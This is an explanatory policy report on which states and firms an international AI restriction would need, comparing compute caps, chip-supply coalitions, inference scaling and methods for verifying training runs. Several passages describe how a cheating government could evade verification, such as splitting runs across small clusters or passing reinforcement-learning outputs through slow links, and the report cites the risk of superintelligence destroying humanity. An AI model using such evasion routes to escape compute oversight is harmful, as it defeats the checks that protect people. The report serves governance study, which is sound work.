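# Which states and firms an AI restriction must cover: measuring by computing power, chip supply and talent

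## What an AI restriction covers, and who would have to join

An AI restriction is a binding limit on building or running certain AI systems, such as a cap on how much computing power a developer may use for one model, or a ban on systems that act on their own across many fields. It binds only the states and firms that accept it, so others can carry on as before unless the members can withhold something they need. Who has to join therefore depends on who holds the inputs needed to build AI. The most capable systems require specialized chips, electricity, data and skilled researchers, and a few countries and companies hold a large share of these.

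On September 23, 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a law would cover companies under American jurisdiction, but on its own it would not restrict a laboratory in Shanghai. How much that matters depends on what resources the laboratory can obtain.

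### Computing power and its units

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. Both take computing power, or "compute". Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress.

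Developers first pre-train a model on general data, then post-train it for particular kinds of work, for example by rewarding correct answers. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question at inference, so a law that covered only pre-training would leave a large gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. To close this gap, the treaty counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters as a training run.

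The usual measure of a training run is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP in this sense is a total, like the miles on an odometer, while a chip's speed is a rate, in operations per second. The two are connected like this:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

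The training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows why large models need thousands of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts it at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, one H100 would take almost 1,300 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would take just under seven weeks.

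Ordinary processors would take far longer still, because an AI chip does many calculations at the same time. The chips also have to work together as one machine, exchanging partial results throughout the run, so a developer wants them close together with very fast links between them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and keeps it from idling while data arrive. The resulting plant is large and expensive and uses a lot of power, so governments can hope to find it.

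Google designs its own AI chips, Huawei sells Chinese ones, and Nvidia has released faster generations since the H100. Analysts therefore convert all chips into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise than 16-bit ones. The MIRI draft starts from 16-bit speed. An H100 counts as one either way, but a chip designed to favor one format can get a different count under each method. Neither method accounts for memory or the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept this omission because they consider operations per second more important. H100-equivalents are good enough for adding up a country's chips, but less informative about what a particular cluster can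 do.

A developer does not have to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A firm can also rent chips in another country and use them over a network, which complicates any count based on where the chips are.

Governments already restrict the chip supply through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them. The United States imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to limit China's ability to buy or make them. According to Belfield, the United States began the controls largely alone but now relies on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Washington still allows some sales to China under license, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders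 agree on human control of military SI*. An export control differs from an AI restriction because it limits what outsiders can buy but leaves the exporting country's own firms free to build whatever they like.

### Three kinds of restriction

A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce directly because nobody can inspect a system for superintelligence before it is built. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also presume that unauthorized AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits are therefore the enforceable part of the ban. Such limits can apply to the size of a training run, the kind of system, or research.

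A cap on training size forbids any run above a set number of FLOP. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs in a band below it. It sets a lower cap on further training of models that existed before the treaty, since a developer could otherwise continue training an existing model. The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but a model that crosses it faces extra scrutiny rather than a ban.

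A cap on FLOP is attractive because an official can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, as Belfield points out. But FLOP is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms become more efficient, a given capability requires less compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year.

A tool-only rule restricts AI by the kind of system. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an online essay against building human-level general AI, describes such a rule in terms of three properties: high capability, generality and autonomy. The rule bars systems that have all three in full. Systems with mainly one stay legal, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (high capability). Systems that combine two also stay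 legal but need much more careful management. If a permitted system acts autonomously, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

A rule against general agents is harder to enforce than a cap on computing power. Developers often make an agent by wrapping a general model in software that lets it plan, use other programs and act. Anyone who has the model's weights, or parameters, can do this, and anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. The rule therefore has to cover people who have never trained a model. The campaign site of Keep The Future Human pairs the rule with tracking of computing power, which helps with large systems but much less with small ones.

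Limits on research address a weakness of a cap on compute, since better algorithms can make models more capable even when compute is held down. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

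Which states and firms must join depends on what the restriction covers. A country that can cut off the supply of chips has strong control over large training runs. It has less control over general agents, because running or adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a large one from scratch. It has even less control over research, because withholding chips makes experiments harder but does not stop anyone from having or publishing ideas.

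### The dispute over membership

Must every state join a restriction, or only those that hold the chips, the factories and the researchers?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement that would let states import advanced AI chips in quantity only if they accept international oversight of their AI developers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to inspections. The plan needs, in Belfield's words, "the active participation of a small group", because the companies at the bottlenecks of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

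Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise cautious countries would stop while the rest continued. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that draws in other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail.

The two positions overlap more than this suggests. The MIRI plan does not require every state to sign. According to the plan, a determined coalition led by Washington and Beijing could bring in other potential developers or restrain those that refuse. Like Belfield's, the plan would deny chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Small states with no chips or laboratories matter little in either plan. The two disagree mainly about China. Belfield sees the benefit of including China in a common oversight body, but thinks a body of American allies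 is more likely, given the general antagonism, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

The two proposals also differ in purpose, which affects how far control over supply can go. Belfield's members keep training larger models under supervision, while MIRI's members stop. Belfield argues, in part, that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon goes out of date, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind. That matters when an outsider has to keep up with members whose models are still improving. Under a cap, the limit is fixed, and an outsider could exceed it with old chips if it had enough of them and ran them for long enough. The same five countries might well be enough for supervised development but too few for a halt.

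Diplomacy so far has followed neither plan. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched a call in September 2026 for control of the most advanced models, with mandatory testing, common standards and possibly a UN body to verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. They set up their own dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Belfield's plan and MIRI's both need US participation, so his position blocks both for now. It does not show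 whether either plan's proposed members would be enough if the politics changed.

### The supplier coalition as a test case

Suppose the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea adopted an AI restriction together, without China. No such regime exists, though these countries cooperate more loosely on export controls. This supplier coalition is a useful test case because it has the control over chip production that Belfield relies on but lacks China, which MIRI considers an essential partner. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures many of them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea produces much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japan supplies chipmaking machines and materials.

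Two terms make the test easier to state. Coverage is the part of the inputs to a restricted activity that members hold or can deny to others. Outside compute is the computing power that non-members can use, wherever the chips stand, so a Chinese company's rented chips in a third country belong in it. The coalition is large enough if outside compute stays too small, for as long as the restriction has to last, for anyone to do what the members have forbidden. To judge that, an assessor has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order:

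1. How much outside compute can the restriction tolerate?
2. Which chips belong in the count: those that do training, those that do inference, or all AI chips?
3. Who holds the chips that already exist? A ban on new sales does not touch them.
4. Which steps in chip-making have so few suppliers that the coalition can deny them to others?
5. Would the five governments agree on what to deny?
6. How many AI chips can China make alone?
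7. How much computing power can outsiders rent or host in third countries, including the Gulf states?
8. If outsiders did get the chips, would electricity or construction hold them back?
9. Can a regime cover researchers, who take what they know with them when they move?
10. Could it sign up firms instead of states?
11. How long does partial coverage last while chips and algorithms keep improving?
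12. Given all of that, can control over supply replace Chinese consent?

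## How much computing power can be left outside

A training run takes a certain number of chips, and a developer who has that number can do the run however many chips other countries own. A coalition's share of the world's AI chips is therefore not enough to show whether its restriction is complete. Even if the members hold 95% of the chips, the other 5% could be enough for a run.

Outsiders can gain computing power even as their share of the world total falls. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 95% of them in member countries, which leaves outsiders with 1 million. If some years later the total has grown to 40 million and the members' share has risen to 97%, outsiders have 1.2 million and can do a larger run than before. Scher and colleagues use this point to argue against monitoring only new chips on the assumption that they will soon far outnumber the old ones. The old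 chips still matter, they argue, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) applies the same reasoning to missing chips. Most AI chips are in a few large data centers that are easy to find, but the rest could still be enough for a large run.

Share of computing power is the right measure for a plan like Belfield's, whose members keep building and want to stay ahead of outsiders. If the members instead stop at a fixed level, the test is whether outsiders could mount a project large enough to reach it.

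### From chips to the size of a run

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve (the utilization) and the running time. Utilization has to be estimated from past runs. Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its H100s each performed 380 to 430 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 38–43% of peak, in a run that used up to 16,384 of them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware, still uses those figures as its reference point for large training runs. A round 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip is therefore a fair assumption. At that rate, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

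The table below applies this rate to several limits from laws and proposals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest limit is a hard cap starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, from Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also proposes the tool-only rule.

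| Training run (FLOP) | What the figure stands for | H100s needed for 100 days | Country's total stock, if a fifth goes to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | 3 | 15 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the MIRI draft | 290 | 1,450 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra scrutiny in the EU | 2,900 | 14,500 |
| 10²⁶ | Former US reporting line | 29,000 | 145,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Illustrative cap | 145,000 | 720,000 |
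| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's cap | 290,000 | 1.45 million |

The last column assumes that a country will put a fifth of its chips into one run, which is a guess. It will not use all of them, because some are serving customers, some are running experiments, and others are too scattered to work together well. A fifth is plausible for a determined effort, but a government could order more.

In a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth is 400,000 chips, which can do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than any limit in the table. The guess of a fifth matters most when the limit is high. The country needs about 14% of its chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would fall short if its industry were a little more scattered. It needs only about 1.4% to reach 10²⁶, and one chip in 7,000 to reach 10²⁴, so for the lowest of these limits any plausible guess about how the country divides its chips gives the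 same result.

The other assumptions could also be off. A developer who trains for a year instead of 100 days needs less than a third as many chips. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 120 chips for 100 days instead of 290. But Meta's figures come from clusters of at most 16,384 chips, and a developer who links 400,000 may well get less out of each one. The choice of limit matters far more than these engineering details, because even the longer run and the faster arithmetic together change the chip count by less than a factor of ten, while the limits in the table span five powers of ten.

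### MIRI's limits

Under the MIRI draft, anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP without asking. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to report the run in advance, give inspectors access to the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and caps further training of pre-treaty models at 10²³. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-chip servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

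The figure of 10²⁴ is a precaution, not an estimate of where danger begins. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use "scaling laws" to forecast from small runs how well a large model will predict text, but these forecasts do not translate neatly into what the model can do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

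MIRI set the limit below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI does not consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense. It wants a margin partly because the treaty would take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model. It also wants one because the best existing models might already be close to doing AI research on their own. Limits below what states already have are unusual, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its signatories scrap dozens of warships.

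The 16-chip limit is meant to fit the limits on training. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At the slower rate in the table, they take about 18 days and five years. A small laboratory can therefore experiment freely, but it would need years to complete a forbidden run.

That limit may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI admits that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Small clusters could also work together. Nineteen 16-chip clusters hold 304 chips, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days if they could share one run without losing speed. The draft treats chips that work on one job as a single cluster, but an inspector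 would still have to discover that they were working together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a cheating government to spread its run over many sites in this way. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centers.

The count must therefore include hidden chips inside member countries as well as outside compute. A member government that overlooks 1,000 chips does little harm under a cap of 10²⁶, but under the MIRI draft those chips are enough for three forbidden runs at once.

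### Objections to a limit on compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only for the milder purpose of picking out models for closer study. They point out that training compute is known in advance, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code, and that a developer who cuts it gets a worse model. However, compute is linked to harm only through several steps. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", its error on the training task, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler would therefore use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs.

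They add that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. MIRI does the reverse, setting an outright ban at a tenth of the threshold at which the EU begins to ask for tests.

The two sides disagree about which mistake is worse. Heim and Koessler worry that a low threshold will burden many harmless models, while MIRI worries that tests come too late, since nobody can test a model until it exists. Barnett explains why this delay might be fatal. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and there is no known way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. This is a good argument for some limit that applies before training, but it does not show that the limit should be 10²⁴, and MIRI says it is not tied to that number.

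Post-training complicates any limit on training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and took 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, and post-training has become more important since. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, an outsider with enough chips for 10²⁴ FLOP might get a model as good as one that would otherwise take 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An assessor should leave at least that much room between the training compute available to outsiders and the amount the coalition fears.

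Other proposals tie the trigger to what a model can do. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests thresholds for the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, the government would give companies reasons to move resources into safer work. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* These triggers are closer to what people fear, but they don't specify a number of chips. Judging whether a coalition can leave China out therefore still requires guessing how much compute the feared capability takes.

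### One coalition, different verdicts

The supplier coalition can be large enough for one restriction and far too small for another. The table below shows two cases, in which the largest outsider has 500,000 or 2 million H100-equivalents and again uses a fifth of them for a 100-day run. These two totals are illustrations, not estimates of China's stock.

| Restriction | 500,000 chips outside (run of 3.5 × 10²⁶) | 2 million chips outside (run of 1.4 × 10²⁷) |
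|---|---|---|
| Cap at 10²⁷ | Large enough | Too small, by a factor of 1.4 |
| Cap at 5 × 10²⁶ | Large enough | Too small, by a factor of 2.8 |
| Cap at 10²⁶ | Too small, by a factor of 3.5 | Too small, by a factor of 14 |
| Halt at 10²⁴ | Too small, by a factor of 350 | Too small, by a factor of 1,400 |

A cap near the frontier is the easiest to protect. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would have grown from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to about 10²⁷ in 2026. With a cap at that level, the coalition could tolerate the largest outsider having well over a million chips. Scher and Thiergart have a similar situation in mind when they write that international cooperation may be unnecessary, "at least in the short term", if there are strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. The security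 matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the result of the run without owning the chips.

A halt at 10²⁴ FLOP is far more demanding. The coalition would have to hold each outside country to about 1,450 chips, or some 180 servers, and would still be relying on that country to use only a fifth of them for the run. MIRI estimates that a run of this size costs around a million dollars, so the halt has to cover rival governments and any company or university that can spend that much on rented chips. A coalition without China could not do that, and one with China would still need most other countries to cooperate, which is why MIRI wants the halt to be global.

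The coalition could set a higher limit for outsiders than for its own members. If a model becomes dangerous only at 10²⁷ FLOP, an outsider with 500,000 chips could do a run 350 times the members' limit and still not build anything catastrophic. The coalition would then be large enough for its purpose, which is to prevent catastrophic models. But this requires knowing how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows. The arrangement would also be hard to sustain politically. Barnett expects states to accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are restrained too, and members would see outsiders building models that they had forbidden themselves to build.

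The tool-only rule does not fit in the table, because people may break it without ever doing a large training run. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes a single cluster of a few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a leading open model of roughly one terabyte. In about ten weeks, they could also do further training equal to one percent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, or 4 × 10²² FLOP, though adjusting all the weights of a model that large would strain their memory. Turning a model into an agent may take no further training. Aguirre's essay also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, but 16 H100s at their peak reach less than a six-thousandth of that.

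Open release also changes who has to be in the coalition. Under a cap on training, each outsider is limited by its own chips. But once one developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain the model, including people inside the member countries. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that a treaty could not stop people from using the released models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Barnett thinks the authorities might still intervene if a developer has shared weights with only a few others, though they could hardly be sure no further copies existed.

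The coverage that the tool-only rule needs therefore depends on how good the released models are. As long as no open model is good enough to build a forbidden system on, the coalition has to cover every developer who could train such a model and might publish it. That list is short and similar to the one for a frontier cap, but omitting a single developer is enough to defeat the rule. Once such a model was released, enforcement would have to reach anyone with a few suitable chips, and the supplier coalition could not do that by refusing to sell new ones.

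## Whether to count training, inference or all AI chips

The same chips can train a model one week and run it for customers the next, so the amount of compute outside the coalition depends on which use worries its members. A regime could count the compute used in single training runs, the compute used to run models, or all installed AI chips.

Most proposals start with training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Only four set numerical limits, and all four cap a run's total FLOP at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Some also limit processing speed or the number of chips in a cluster. The strictest outright ban on speed starts at 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly the peak of 10,000 H100s.

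Counting training runs leaves out the experiments before a run and everything people do with the model afterwards. Counting inference leaves out a developer who has trained a dangerous model but not yet used it, and the total can change from hour to hour. Counting all installed chips includes every chip an outsider could use, but it treats chips used to select advertisements the same as chips in a cluster built for training.

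### How capability moves from training to inference

Reinforcement learning has blurred the line between training and inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4.

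A developer can also use more compute on each question after training. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, produce many answers and choose among them, or split a task among many agents working in parallel. None of this changes the weights, so it doesn't count toward a training cap.

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The evidence Ord cites suggests ten times more inference improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Four tenfold increases in inference would then be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute, so a thousandfold gain is a reasonable middle guess. But gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, and they are largest on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics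 and coding.

The extra inference also ties up chips. An outsider with enough chips to run a million copies of a model could run only a hundred at 10,000 times the usual inference. The outsider might match a much larger model on a few important problems, but not across a whole economy or research program. A few problems are enough for some purposes, such as Ord's example of someone looking for information on chemical or biological weapons. A training cap and a limit on the number of chips both give little protection against that person, though the chip limit does restrict large-scale use.

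High inference costs also make an open-weight model less useful to people without chips. An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), held that rapid growth in inference would make open-weight models less important, while the October version says "somewhat" less important.

Inference can also be used to train models. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with 25,000 games in each round. Within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, was 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it didn't, so much of its strength still came from inference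 during play. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models.

If the method works, a training cap has to include the compute that produced the training data, wherever it was used, and this could be hard to trace. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. In such a case, the inference runs on a member's chips but benefits an outsider, so a count of the outsider's own chips misses that compute.

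Ord does not want governments to drop training thresholds. Large models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test models with ample inference compute. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, pointing out that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code all ignore inference, and calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that training compute alone is no longer enough to predict capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. But a regulator can't know in advance how much inference will be used, because it depends on how much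 each user is willing to spend.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The final training run of a released model takes only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

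These shares have wide margins of error. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each Chinese run from its FLOP, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a range of utilization rates. They also measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Serving customers takes much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spends a smaller share of its compute budget on customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least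 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That last use is inference, so the filing doesn't give a figure for training alone.

These figures help check the earlier assumption that a country could put a fifth of its chips into one run. If a laboratory uses half of its compute for research and development, and a tenth of that for final training runs, then final runs take about 5% of its compute over a year. Doing all of that training in a single 100-day run would require about 18% of its chips. A fifth is therefore an ordinary share for one laboratory, but it would be ambitious for a country because the government would have to pool chips from many firms.

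No single laboratory uses close to a fifth of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centers had probably put only 12 to 16 million into operation. Epoch AI's later median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million, or 38–51% of that operating total. Much of the rest probably runs recommender systems, smaller developers' models and non-language AI.

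A regime that counted only the frontier laboratories' compute would therefore miss about half or more of the world's AI chips. The gap may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's, their combined share will double in about two and a half years.

Chips can also change users quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may have no operational control over the chips a cloud company uses to serve the developer's models, and so can't switch them to research. A government with authority over the cloud company could still order the switch.

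### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

How two chips compare depends on whether they are training a model or generating text. Training relies heavily on arithmetic speed, because the chip processes many pieces of text together and uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. The same is true of prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes a user's prompt. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must reread the weights for each token. Decode therefore relies heavily on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory.

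According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second and has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second and has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The B300 therefore does 4-bit arithmetic 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT but moves data only twice as fast.

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so a single conversation needs about four operations for every byte the chip reads. The B300 could do almost 1,700 operations in the time it takes to read that byte, which means that nearly all its arithmetic capacity would go to waste. Operators avoid this by serving many conversations at once, since one reading of the weights can serve them all:

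$$\text{conversations at which the limits balance} = \frac{\text{operations per second}}{4 \times \text{bytes per second}}$$

This gives about 125 conversations for the 950DT and 420 for the B300. The B300 is twice as fast below 125 conversations, where bandwidth limits both chips, and almost seven times as fast above 420, where arithmetic limits both. In practice the chip also has to read the stored context of each conversation, so bandwidth matters even with large batches.

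The gap between the two companies' total output also depends on the measure. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relies on Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's output in 2028 will be about 100 times Huawei's in arithmetic but only 32 times in memory bandwidth. In this projection, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and gets 9 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte (11 × 9 ≈ 100) but only 2.9 times as much bandwidth (11 × 2.9 ≈ 32).

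Measuring the world's AI chips by memory bandwidth gives about the same total as measuring them by arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 estimate of 70 million terabytes a second for the memory bandwidth of all AI chips. An H100 has about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this equals some 21 million H100s, close to the 20 million that the arithmetic count gives. But Huawei's projected 2028 output is equivalent to about 1 million H100s by arithmetic and 2.8 million by bandwidth, so a coalition that used the usual arithmetic count could underestimate China's capacity to run models by a factor of almost three.

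Neither measure accounts for software, and Huawei's software probably makes its chips less useful than their specifications suggest, especially for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### How an inspector could tell training from inference

A treaty between rivals would need an independent technical check on developers' training compute figures. Existing rules rely on developers to report those figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no such check in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

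Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chip-hours. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, those chip-hours are accounted for, and the operator then has to show that too few remain for a forbidden run. But to repeat the work, inspectors need the code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

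Another of their methods avoids this by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips within a group of, say, 128 can exchange data quickly, but the group has only a slow link to the outside. Large training runs usually spread over many such groups, which must regularly share gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, would need to send 2 terabytes in each exchange. This would take 23 days over a link of one megabyte a second, though the same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second.

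The method works much better for a high cap than for a low one. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, a single group of 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months without using the outside link. Reinforcement learning is also a problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that it needs fewer updates between devices. Separate groups could generate attempts for days and send them out as ordinary text. A link slow enough to stop training might also block legitimate work with images or video.

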